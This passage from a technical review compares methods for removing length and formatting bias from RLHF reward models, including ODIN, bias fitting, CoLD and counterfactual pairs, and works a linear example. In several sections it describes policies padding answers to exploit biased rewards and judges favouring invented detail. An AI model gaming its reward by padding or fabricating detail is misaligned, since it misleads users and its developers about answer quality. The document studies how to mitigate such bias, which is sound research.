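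They then used the adjusted scores to train policies by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reinforcement learning stage. For each of 60,000 prompts, the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring responses out of five formed the pair. These are the AlpacaEval results for Llama-3-8B with FsfairX as the reward model:

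| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 26.1% | 32.1% | 1,968 |
| Unadjusted scores | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| Fixed penalty | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 |
| Local regression | 43.1% | 47.1% | 1,929 |
| Neuron replacement | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |

The policy trained with the fixed penalty has the highest length-controlled win rate, but the lowest raw win rate among the trained policies. Neither measure is enough to show which policy is better, because the raw rate includes any preference the judge has for length, while the length-controlled rate can remove credit for useful detail. Huang and colleagues, who introduced this training set-up for local regression, reported length-controlled gains of about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma, compared with 5.3 points here.

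Neuron replacement raised the length-controlled rate in all four combinations of the two language models and two reward models, and raised the raw rate in three. It also raised scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, in three of the four combinations, but by at most one point.

A developer could make neuron replacement more like a DIF analysis by selecting neurons whose activations differ between the wordy and concise correct solutions that Fein and colleagues used, instead of neurons whose activations correlate with length across unrelated responses. Neurons that track correctness would then be less likely to be selected.

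## How can a reward model be trained to ignore length and format?

Developers can also change how they train the reward model, rather than correcting its scores or activations afterwards. They can add a loss term that penalizes correlation between scores and length, or add comparisons in which length doesn't predict which response is better. Retraining takes more compute than fitting a regression, but it lets the network learn to rely on other evidence of quality, which subtracting a curve from finished scores can't do.

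### A separate score for length

Much of the later work builds on *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). It gives the reward model two final layers, or heads, on top of the same network. One head produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. The usual Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum, so the two heads together have to predict the rater's choice. A second loss separates them:

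length loss = |ρ(r_Q, ℓ)| − ρ(r_L, ℓ),

where ρ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of responses. This loss is lowest when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a correlation of 1. A third loss pushes the two heads' weights to be perpendicular, so that they rely on different features of the network. After training, the developer discards r_L and uses r_Q as the reward.

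The length head resembles a DIF term in a measurement model, such as the γ·ℓ term in the rating models described earlier. A DIF term needs an anchor to separate length bias from real quality, and ODIN has none. It assumes that quality is uncorrelated with length, so discarding the length head can also remove credit for useful detail.

The experiments used Vicuna-7B and 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations ranked by people. The quality score's correlation with length was −0.03, and accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on pairs where the longer response was preferred and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% on pairs where the shorter one was preferred, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing.

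Some of the remaining gap may reflect real quality. But a network can also satisfy the length loss while still favoring longer answers, because that loss pools responses to different prompts and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine the constant C(x). Suppose the answers to one prompt are 50 and 150 tokens long and score 0 and 1, while the answers to another are 250 and 350 tokens long and score −0.5 and 0.5. The correlation between score and length is exactly zero, yet the longer answer scores one point higher on both prompts. A network can do this by lowering C(x) for prompts that usually get long answers.

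Like local regression, the pooled correlation can lower the scores of long responses that a reward model already underrates. Using differences in score and length between two responses to the same prompt would avoid both problems.

*ODIN* also tested the reward in reinforcement learning, comparing policies whose answers had similar average lengths so that a judge's preference for length would not decide the result. With GPT-4 as the judge on 300 prompts, ODIN's policies did better than policies trained on an ordinary reward model at every average length above 210 tokens, even when the ordinary policies were trained with a length penalty and a cap on rewards. Eight students who compared answers to 60 prompts at three matched lengths also preferred ODIN's policies at each length.

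### Curved length effects

A Pearson correlation measures only how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so a reward model could favour medium-length answers over both short and long ones and still have a correlation of zero. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, estimate the shape of the length effect before removing it:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, which picks up a length bias.
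2. Train a small second network f, whose only input is the length of the response, to maximise |ρ(r, f(ℓ))|.
3. Continue training the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss plus |ρ(r, f(ℓ))|, which now acts as a penalty. Switch between training the two networks every eight steps, so that the curve keeps up with the changing scores.

The average reward at each length, or a rescaling of it, correlates better with the reward than any other function of length. Bias fitting therefore estimates much the same curve as Huang and colleagues' local regression, and relies on the same assumption about average quality.

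In the experiments, the fitted curve rose in almost a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would remove too little from the steep part and too much from the flat part.

Zhao and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on 30,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. The table shows how often each model's choice matched the human choice.

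| Training | Qwen, preferred response longer | Qwen, preferred response shorter | Gemma, preferred response longer | Gemma, preferred response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Fixed length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Bias fitting nearly eliminates the difference in Gemma's accuracy between the two kinds of pair, and overall accuracy hardly changes for either model. But equal accuracy isn't necessarily the right target, since the raters may have had good reasons to choose longer answers more often. Zhao and colleagues accept that people often favour detailed responses and that some users ask for them.

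Each reward model was also used to relabel 8,000 pairs for DPO training. GPT-4 then compared the trained policies' answers with the starting model's. The Qwen policy trained on bias-fitted labels won 67.3% of comparisons, against 61.7% with ordinary labels and 63.2% with ODIN's. Its answers averaged 757 characters, against 1,089 with ordinary labels. The win rates are not adjusted for length, so any bias toward length in GPT-4 would have counted against the shorter answers. For Gemma, the win rate rose only from 59.8% to 61.6%.

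### Prompts that call for longer answers

Both of these methods try to remove the effect of length on every prompt, although a request for a detailed explanation needs a longer answer than a simple factual question. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, keep ODIN's two heads and add a third that depends only on the prompt:

reward = r_Q + p(x) · r_L.

p(x) sets how much of the length score counts toward the combined reward, with zero removing it entirely. In a DIF model, p(x) would be a length coefficient that varies from task to task. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the combined reward and to each of the first two heads separately, and adds ODIN's losses to keep those two heads from learning the same thing.

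Bu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B reward models on WebGPT. For one baseline, they balanced the training data so that the preferred response was longer as often as it was shorter, and by similar amounts.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Preferred response longer | Preferred response shorter | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 81% | 36% | 0.51 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 56% | 63% | −0.11 |
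| ODIN | 57.9% | 55% | 61% | −0.07 |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 70% | 53% | −0.02 |

Bu and colleagues call the pairs in the third column "length-sensitive" and those in the fourth "length-neutral", but they sorted the pairs by which response won, not by what the prompt asked for. The table therefore can't show whether p(x) identifies prompts that need long answers. Giving every prompt the same moderate length bonus might produce similar numbers.

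A more relevant comparison covered four Reddit forums, where human ratings followed length more closely in some forums than in others. The adaptive model's reliance on length matched that pattern better than ODIN's did. But four forums is a small sample, and the accuracy gain over ordinary training didn't carry over to two other base models. With Llama-3-8B, accuracy was 64.5% with ordinary training and 63.3% with the adaptive method. With Vicuna-13B, it was 63.3% and 62.9%. The adaptive method still beat ODIN on both models.

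Reinforcement learning with the adaptive reward produced answers about 13% shorter than with the ordinary reward. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the adaptive policy's answers won 37%, lost 28% and tied the rest. A policy could still increase its reward by padding its answers wherever p(x) is high, because the restored length score is based on raters' preferences, not evidence that the extra words help.

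Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, use the length limits stated in some prompts to train a reward model to distinguish between following a length instruction and preferring length. They first showed that ordinary reward models depended little on the prompt. When they replaced every prompt with the words "empty prompt", the accuracy of a model built on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct rose from 62.8% to 65.2%, and the model chose the same response as before in 92% of pairs.

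Their method adds comparisons in which the response stays the same and the prompt changes. Suppose the preferred response has 120 words. It should score higher with the original prompt than with a version that adds a limit of 80 words, which it breaks. If the rejected response has 60 words, it should score higher with the 80-word limit, which it meets, than without it. The added loss is

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x with broken limit, preferred)) − λ · log σ(r(x with met limit, rejected) − r(x, rejected)),

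where λ sets the weight of the second kind of comparison. Length alone can't determine either result, because the same response appears on both sides. The constant C(x) no longer cancels, however, because the prompts differ.

These comparisons don't directly teach the model that length is irrelevant when a prompt sets no limit. Cai and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to recognise length explicitly will rely on it less by accident. Their evidence is the accuracy of their reward models on pairs that GPT-4o had rewritten so that the better response was the longer one as often as the shorter one. Across six base models, accuracy was 54% to 61% with ordinary training, 56% to 68% with ODIN and 70% to 73% with their method.

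Both kinds of comparison were necessary. Accuracy on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct was 71% with both, 58% to 59% with only one, and 61% with ordinary training. A model trained only on broken limits can learn to lower the score whenever the prompt mentions a limit, and a model trained only on met limits can learn to raise it.

Cai and colleagues also trained a small policy using reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With their method, the policy won 49% of comparisons with the starting model, compared with 45% for ODIN and 40% for ordinary training. Its answers were less than half as long as those from ordinary training.

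### Correctness labels in maths

Maths solutions have an advantage over open-ended answers because training can use labels that show whether each step is correct. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses these labels to reduce length bias in process reward models, which score each step of a solution. In its experiments, a process reward model gave steps higher scores after they were lengthened, either by duplicating text or by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them more wordily.

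CoLD trains a second network, the bias estimator b, alongside the reward model. Random noise in the estimator's input makes it harder to learn the meaning of a step, so the estimator should rely more on surface features. Training fits r·σ(b) to the correctness labels, penalises correlation between r and step length, and encourages correlation between b and step length. The corrected score is then

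r·σ(b) − c·σ(b) − α·ℓ = (r − c)·σ(b) − α·ℓ,

where the developer chooses c and α.

A weakness of the right-hand side is that a higher b lowers the score only if r is below c. If c is 0.5 and a step has an r of 0.9, raising σ(b) from 0.6 to 0.8 increases the first term from 0.24 to 0.32. The estimator then raises the score of a wordy step, and only the length penalty α·ℓ counteracts the increase.

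Zheng and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write 16 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of competition problems, and GSM-Plus, a harder variant of the GSM8K school problems. They then used each reward model to pick one solution per problem.

| Correction | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 average length | GSM-Plus accuracy | GSM-Plus average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 556 | 71.0% | 325 |
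| Fixed length penalty | 44.8% | 495 | 71.5% | 300 |
| Local regression | 39.0% | 591 | 69.6% | 300 |
| Adaptive | 43.0% | 595 | 72.2% | 364 |
| CoLD | 49.2% | 313 | 73.8% | 203 |

Without the length penalty, CoLD's accuracy on MATH500 was still 48.2%, but the average length was 495. When the penalty was kept but the bias estimator was trained separately from the reward model, accuracy was 48.0% and the average length was 370. With neither the penalty nor joint training, accuracy was 44.8%, the same as with no correction. Adding either the penalty or joint training to the bias estimator was enough for most of the gain in accuracy. The gains were smaller when weaker models wrote the solutions. On MATH500, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 37.2% with MetaMath-Mistral-7B and from 30.4% to 31.4% with MuggleMath-13B. Zheng and colleagues also used CoLD to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, which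 became more accurate and wrote shorter solutions.

CoLD's correlation penalty pools correct and incorrect steps, so if correct steps tend to be longer, it also discourages score differences that reflect correctness. Calculating the correlation separately for correct and incorrect steps would be closer to a DIF analysis, because it would use correctness as the matching criterion.

### Pairs that change one feature

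Test developers can write two versions of a question that differ in one feature, such as the wording, to find out whether that feature causes DIF. Counterfactual pairs apply the same idea to reward models. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) starts with pairs in which raters preferred the longer response, A, to the shorter one, B. GPT-4o-mini then writes two kinds of variant. A′ keeps the meaning of A but is about as long as B, while A″ is about as long as A but has different content.

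If a reward model prefers A to B, but prefers B to most versions of A′, Kim and colleagues conclude that it chose A for its length. They then train the reward model to prefer B to A′ and A to A″. The loss for each pair is

max(0, 0.5 − r(preferred) + r(other)),

which is zero once the preferred response leads by half a point.

The first of these labels is questionable because it comes from a reward model's choice between B and A′ and favours the response that the raters rejected. If shortening A removed something useful, B may be better than A′ even though the raters were right to prefer A to B.

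Kim and colleagues generated about 945,000 variants from 50,000 original pairs. Their test flagged 47% of the original pairs as length-biased, which yielded 412,286 training pairs. They used these to retrain an existing reward model built on OpenLLaMA-3B. After retraining, the model's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3% on Chatbot Arena pairs in which users had preferred a much shorter response.

The retrained model no longer favours the longer response, but on these pairs it picks the better one no more often than guessing would. Its average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, but guessing would also score about 50% there. Accuracy fell from 71.8% to 49.1% on ordinary chat and rose from 33.4% to 52.9% on safety questions.

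Policies trained on the counterfactual rewards still did better. Against Llama-2-7B-chat, two of them had length-controlled win rates of 36% and 37%, compared with 19% for the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. Their raw win rates rose less, from 28% to between 31% and 33%, and their answers were about half as long. The shorter answers probably explain much of the length-controlled gain, because a reward model whose accuracy is close to chance seems unlikely to teach a policy much about quality. ODIN's policy had a raw win rate of only 11%, but Kim and colleagues trained it with different software and settings.

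### Does rewriting leave quality unchanged?

Counterfactual training assumes that a rewrite changes a response's length without changing its quality. If shortening a response lowers its real quality by 0.3 points but training treats the two versions as equally good, the reward model learns to overrate short responses by 0.3 points. This is the same error as choosing a biased anchor in a DIF analysis.

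Kim and colleagues checked their rewrites with a classifier that judged whether two responses had the same meaning. But they trained it on the same rewrites, labelling each pair by the instruction GPT-4o-mini had received. The classifier could therefore predict the labels by recognising the style of each kind of rewrite, such as stock filler phrases, without detecting lost meaning. It kept more than 98% of the rewrites, and they report no human check.

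Their own examples suggest that quality does change. One original response discusses a musician's albums. A longer version, meant to have the same content, is more tedious to read because it adds phrases such as "it's worth mentioning that". A version meant to have worse content at the same length is more informative because it names two of the musician's hit songs, but the training rule ranks it below the vaguer original.

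Cai and colleagues' method changes only the prompt, so training requires no rewritten responses, but their test set includes some. They asked GPT-4o to lengthen responses by adding "relevant details or elaborations", which could easily improve them. GPT-4o also checked whether each rewrite was as good as the original. Twenty volunteers then judged ten pairs each and agreed with the test set's labels 90.5% of the time.

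This is good evidence that the better response in each pair usually remained better after rewriting. It doesn't show that each response was as good as its own rewrite, since the volunteers didn't compare the two. Cai and colleagues also told the volunteers to ignore length and format, so the results don't show whether readers would find the longer versions tiresome.

A more direct check would be to have people compare each response with its rewrite, without telling them which is the original, and to analyse shortened and lengthened versions separately. The developer could then train the reward model to match the measured difference instead of assuming that it is zero. For example, if people preferred the original to a shortened version 60% of the time, the target gap under the Bradley-Terry model would be ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points.

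Formatting is easier than length to vary without changing the content. Some of the rewrites by Kim and colleagues turned prose into bullet points, but these also changed the length. The main results for all six methods concern length. The correlation losses would work equally well with a count of bold phrases or list items. For paired training, a developer could score plain and formatted versions of each response and penalise the difference between the two scores, after checking with readers which prompts benefit from formatting.

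## How much of the length effect should be removed, and how much does each method remove?

Two methods can give very different length corrections for the same reward model, even if both calculations are right, because they estimate different quantities. A developer might want to remove any of these:

- the whole association between score and length, so that long and short responses to a prompt get the same average score
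- the reward model's bias relative to human raters, so that length affects the score only as much as it affects people's ratings
- the direct effect of length at fixed quality, so that two equally good responses get the same score even if raters would choose the longer one.

Local regression and ODIN are meant to remove the whole association between length and reward. Maia Polo and colleagues aim to remove the length bias relative to raters, and Fein and colleagues aim to remove the direct effect of length.

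### Useful content and padding

A response can be long because it contains useful content or because it contains padding. In the causal diagram below, each arrow means that one thing affects the next:

useful content → quality → reward

useful content → length → reward

padding → length → reward

Useful content raises quality and adds words, so reward and length would be correlated even if the reward model ignored length. The total association between them combines this correlation with the direct effect of length on reward. Length also has a direct effect on human ratings, and the reward model's bias relative to raters is the difference in strength between the two direct effects.

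Padding can also worsen a response by making the answer harder to find or boring the reader. If this happens often enough, long responses are worse on average, and the whole association is smaller than the direct effect.

Kim and colleagues draw a similar diagram, with content and length as two causes of the response that can also affect each other. They conclude that ordinary response pairs can't isolate the effect of length, because responses that differ in length usually differ in content too. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* instead puts length between the language model and the judge's preference, and treats the effect that passes through length as unwanted. Its "direct effect" is the effect of switching language models while holding length fixed, not the direct effect of length.

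### Do judges reward length or information?

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two using GPT-4 as both writer and judge. They divide quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and information mass, which they measure by conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the text is given the prompt). Pasting the same answer three times adds length but no information, and answers repeated this way won less than half of their comparisons with ordinary ones. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost clearly. When GPT-4 wrote answers without this repetition or irrelevant detail, detailed answers did better than ordinary ones, and ordinary ones did better than concise ones.

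This suggests that GPT-4's preference for long answers came mostly from their content. The result is weaker evidence about subtle padding, because a judge can easily notice that an answer appears three times. Conditional entropy is also a poor measure of useful content, since an invented fact can be just as unpredictable as a true one.

Judges do reward invented facts. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that judge answers to questions about images. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park, which the image doesn't show, and the judge picks an answer that makes up a name over one that avoids giving a name.

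On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of pairs in which people preferred the more informative answer, but on 26.3% of pairs in which they preferred the less informative one. This gap was 59 points, compared with 32.9 points when Zou and colleagues split the pairs by length instead. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the informativeness gap was still 44.6 points, and it ranged from 26 to 45.5 points across four judges and two benchmarks.

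Some of this gap may be reasonable. People preferred the more informative answer in about two thirds of the pairs, so a judge that can't tell which answer is correct has good reason to choose it. GPT-4o also labelled which answers were more informative, so the labels may reflect its own preferences as a judge. But a length correction can't remove the preference for false detail, because it penalises true and false detail alike and doesn't affect the choice between answers of the same length.

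### What each method estimates in a linear model

A constructed example makes it possible to compare the methods, because we know the right answers in advance. Let q be the quality of a response and L its length. Both are relative to other responses to the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant C(x) drops out. Both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.4. The reward r and the human rating h are

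r = q + 0.3L + u

h = q + 0.1L + e.

Here u stands for the reward model's mistakes about quality and e for the rater's. Each has a variance of 0.5 and is independent of everything else. The numbers are invented, but they give the rating a reliability of 0.69, the same as that of the single trained rater in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*

The direct effect of length on the reward is 0.30, and the bias relative to raters is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The total association between length and reward is 0.70, because a response that is one standard deviation longer is also 0.4 better on average.

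**Residualising** regresses r on L alone. The slope is the covariance of r and L divided by the variance of L:

(0.4 + 0.3) / 1 = 0.70.

Equating without an anchor gives the same result. The average reward at length L is 0.7L, and the conversion removes all of it.

**Matching on the human rating** regresses r on both h and L. To find the coefficients, first remove from each variable the part that length predicts:

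1. The part of quality that length doesn't predict has a variance of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84.
2. The remaining part of the rating has a variance of 0.84 + 0.5 = 1.34, because it also contains the rater's mistakes.
3. The remaining parts of r and h have only quality in common, so their covariance is 0.84.
4. The coefficient on the rating is therefore 0.84 / 1.34 = 0.63.
5. The rating itself rises by 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 per unit of length, so the length coefficient is 0.70 − 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.39.

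With an error-free rating, the variance in step 2 would be 0.84 and the coefficient on the rating would be 1. The length coefficient would then be 0.70 − 0.5 = 0.20, which is the bias relative to raters. The rater's mistakes nearly double this estimate of the bias.

**Edited pairs** change L and leave q alone. If the longer version is one unit longer, its reward is higher by 0.30 on average.

**Solving back from a prediction**, as a linear version of Bridge would, regresses h on r and L. The coefficient on r is again 0.84 / 1.34 = 0.63, and the coefficient on L is 0.5 − 0.63 × 0.70 = 0.06. Rearranging h = 0.63r + 0.06L gives

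r = h / 0.63 − (0.06 / 0.63)L,

so the length effect appears to be about −0.10. The reward model favours length more than the raters do, but this method suggests that it favours length less.

The table also shows the effect of subtracting each estimate, multiplied by L, from the reward. Each of the last two columns repeats the calculation with one change.

| Method | Estimated length effect | Direct effect left after correction | Estimate if quality and length are uncorrelated | Estimate with four raters per response |
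|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residualising, or equating without an anchor | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Matching on a noisy human rating | 0.39 | −0.09 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Matching on an error-free human rating | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Edited pairs of equal quality | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Predicting the human rating and solving back | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.10 |

Residualising replaces a length bonus of 0.30 with a length penalty of 0.40, so the corrected model has a larger bias than the original. Residualising recovers the direct effect only if quality and length are uncorrelated. Matching on an error-free rating leaves a bonus of 0.10, the same as the raters' own preference for length.

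Averaging ratings from four raters whose mistakes are independent cuts the noise variance from 0.5 to 0.125, which lowers the matching estimate from 0.39 to 0.26. Averaging doesn't reduce the error in the method that solves back from a prediction, because that error comes from the reward model's mistakes.

Accuracy on a fixed set of responses is a poor guide to how much of the length effect to remove. In this example, the uncorrected reward correlates at 0.83 with quality. Removing exactly the direct effect lowers the correlation to 0.82, and residualising lowers it to 0.73. As with Bridge's predictions, the length bonus partly offsets the reward model's other errors, but only until a policy starts padding its answers.

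### The same paradox in studies of pay

Labour economists faced this problem when testing whether employers pay men more than equally productive women. Goldberger (1984), in *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination*, discusses two methods. Direct regression compares the salaries of men and women with the same measured qualifications. Reverse regression compares the qualifications of men and women with the same salary. If we replace salary with reward, sex with length and measured qualifications with human ratings, direct regression is the same as matching on the rating, and reverse regression is the same as solving back from a prediction.

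Direct and reverse regression can contradict each other. At the University of Illinois, men earned about $2,000 more than women with the same number of publications, which suggests discrimination against women. But women had published about two fewer articles in five years than men on the same salary, which suggests discrimination against men. In a study of 274 bank employees, direct regression estimated that men were overpaid by about 16%, while reverse regression estimated about 3%.

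Goldberger shows that both results can come from one simple model in which measured qualifications are a noisy measure of true ones. If men are better qualified on average, direct regression overstates discrimination and reverse regression understates it, so the true value lies between the two estimates. In the linear example, the estimates of 0.39 and −0.10 lie on either side of 0.20. A developer could report both as bounds, although here they have opposite signs and so don't show whether the effect is positive or negative. If raters gave long responses lower average ratings, direct regression would give the lower bound instead of the upper one.

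Goldberger found that reverse regression, which some economists had argued was unbiased, is unbiased in this model only if productivity and sex determine salary exactly, with no random part. For a reward model, this would mean that u is zero and any errors it makes about quality are due to length.

The bounds also depend on what kind of measure the rating is. In Goldberger's second model, qualifications are an incomplete guide to productivity, but what they leave out is unrelated to sex, so direct regression is unbiased. Williams (2015) points out in *Discrimination*, lecture notes with the full derivations, that reverse regression remains biased in this model even if salary has no random part. Matching on verified correctness could fit this model, since correctness leaves out clarity, but the match would be unbiased only if equally correct long and short responses were equally clear on average.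 That is doubtful when the long responses are wordy.

### Why more responses don't help

The error from matching on a noisy rating doesn't shrink as the number of responses grows. If the reward model in the example had the raters' length preference of 0.1, matching on one noisy rating would give a length effect of 0.19 instead of zero. A larger sample would make that false result more statistically significant.

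Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise in hot weather. In simulated data for 120 days, controlling for the recorded temperature removed the link between them. Controlling instead for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a correlation of 0.33. They found a false link in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

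Even good measures can produce too many false positives in large samples. With 30,000 observations, a reliability of 0.8 and correlations of only 0.2, a test at the 5% level gave a false positive 25% of the time. Audits of reward models can be that large because scoring a response takes little compute.

More ratings per response help, and two are enough to correct the estimate if the raters' mistakes are independent. In the example, the covariance between two raters' ratings is 0.84 after the part that length predicts is removed, because the ratings then share only quality. Using 0.84 instead of 1.34 in step 4 gives a coefficient of 1 on the rating and the correct length effect of 0.20. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which make this correction for several measures at once. If raters make the same mistakes about the same responses, the covariance is too high and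 some of the error remains.

### What edited pairs estimate

Economists also test for discrimination by experiment. Williams describes a study in which researchers answered job advertisements with more than 5,000 CVs and randomly assigned the names. CVs with white-sounding names got a call back 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for equivalent CVs with African-American-sounding names. The researchers didn't need a regression to adjust for qualifications, because they chose the qualifications themselves.

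Editing a response's length is harder than changing a name on a CV, because the edit can change other things. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o corrected typing errors even when asked to change only one particular feature. To test the effect, they added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make the reviews begin with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which could be mistaken for an effect of the opening letter. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6.

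Their method therefore compares the rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite, and ignores the original. For a long response, the estimated effect of length is

r(shortened, then lengthened again) − r(shortened).

GPT-4o has rewritten both texts, so its habits cancel if they are the same in both directions and add a fixed amount to the reward. On several leading reward models, this method gave much smaller length effects than comparing the average scores of long and short responses. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of the simpler comparison. Similarly, in the linear example, the simple comparison gives 0.70 and edited pairs give 0.30.

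Rewriting twice removes the typing errors because GPT-4o corrects them whether it is lengthening or shortening the text. It can't remove changes that depend on the direction of the rewrite, and these probably include changes in useful content, because lengthening tends to add detail and shortening tends to remove it. If the longer version in the linear example is also better by 0.1, edited pairs give 0.40 instead of 0.30.

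Having people judge the same pairs solves this problem when measuring the reward model's bias relative to raters. The extra 0.1 of quality also raises the human preference from 0.10 to 0.20, so the difference between the reward model and the raters is still 0.20. The effect of quality cancels exactly only if the reward model and the raters give quality the same weight on a common scale.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this design for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They made 100 pairs for each feature by rewriting twice, collected three human judgements per pair, and compared the majority judgement with the choices of four reward models and three language-model judges. The models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of the list pairs and the wordier version in 60.1% of the length pairs.

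Lists have a large direct effect on reward model scores but little bias relative to raters. The reward models strongly favoured lists, but people chose them about as often, and the models and people disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. A developer therefore has almost nothing to correct if the goal is to match human preference, but a large effect to remove if the goal is for lists never to affect the score. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models against lists, disagreement with people rose to 17.3%.

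The difference between how often reward models and people choose the flattering version is a better measure of bias than how often they disagree. Reward models and people chose the flattering version at similar rates, yet they disagreed on 40.6% of those pairs. If both chose at random, they would disagree half the time without either being biased. With 100 pairs, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so detecting a small bias takes many more pairs.

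### The data each target requires

To remove the whole association between length and score, a developer needs only the scores and lengths of several responses to each prompt. Different kinds of responses must overlap in length, a condition called positivity. If one kind is always short, its score at longer lengths can only be extrapolated from the regression.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* tested an extreme case by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the bad results to length, so length control raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on the length coefficient reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval doesn't check for overlap, and suggests prompting language models for shorter or longer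 answers where it is missing. Hu and colleagues avoid the extrapolation by comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

Estimating the bias relative to raters requires human judgements of the same responses that the reward model scores. With ordinary responses, at least some need two or more independent ratings so that the analyst can correct for noise. With edited pairs, one judgement per pair is enough if there are many pairs, because random mistakes average out. In both cases, the developer has to put rewards and ratings on a common scale before subtracting the estimated bias from the reward.

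Measuring the direct effect of length requires edited pairs and evidence that the edit left quality unchanged. Ordinary preferences can't provide that evidence, because if people prefer the longer version by 0.1, they may like length itself or the edit may have improved the response. Verified answers or experts can help separate these explanations. The developer must also decide beforehand whether being quick to read is part of quality, because if it is, a padded version is worse than the original.
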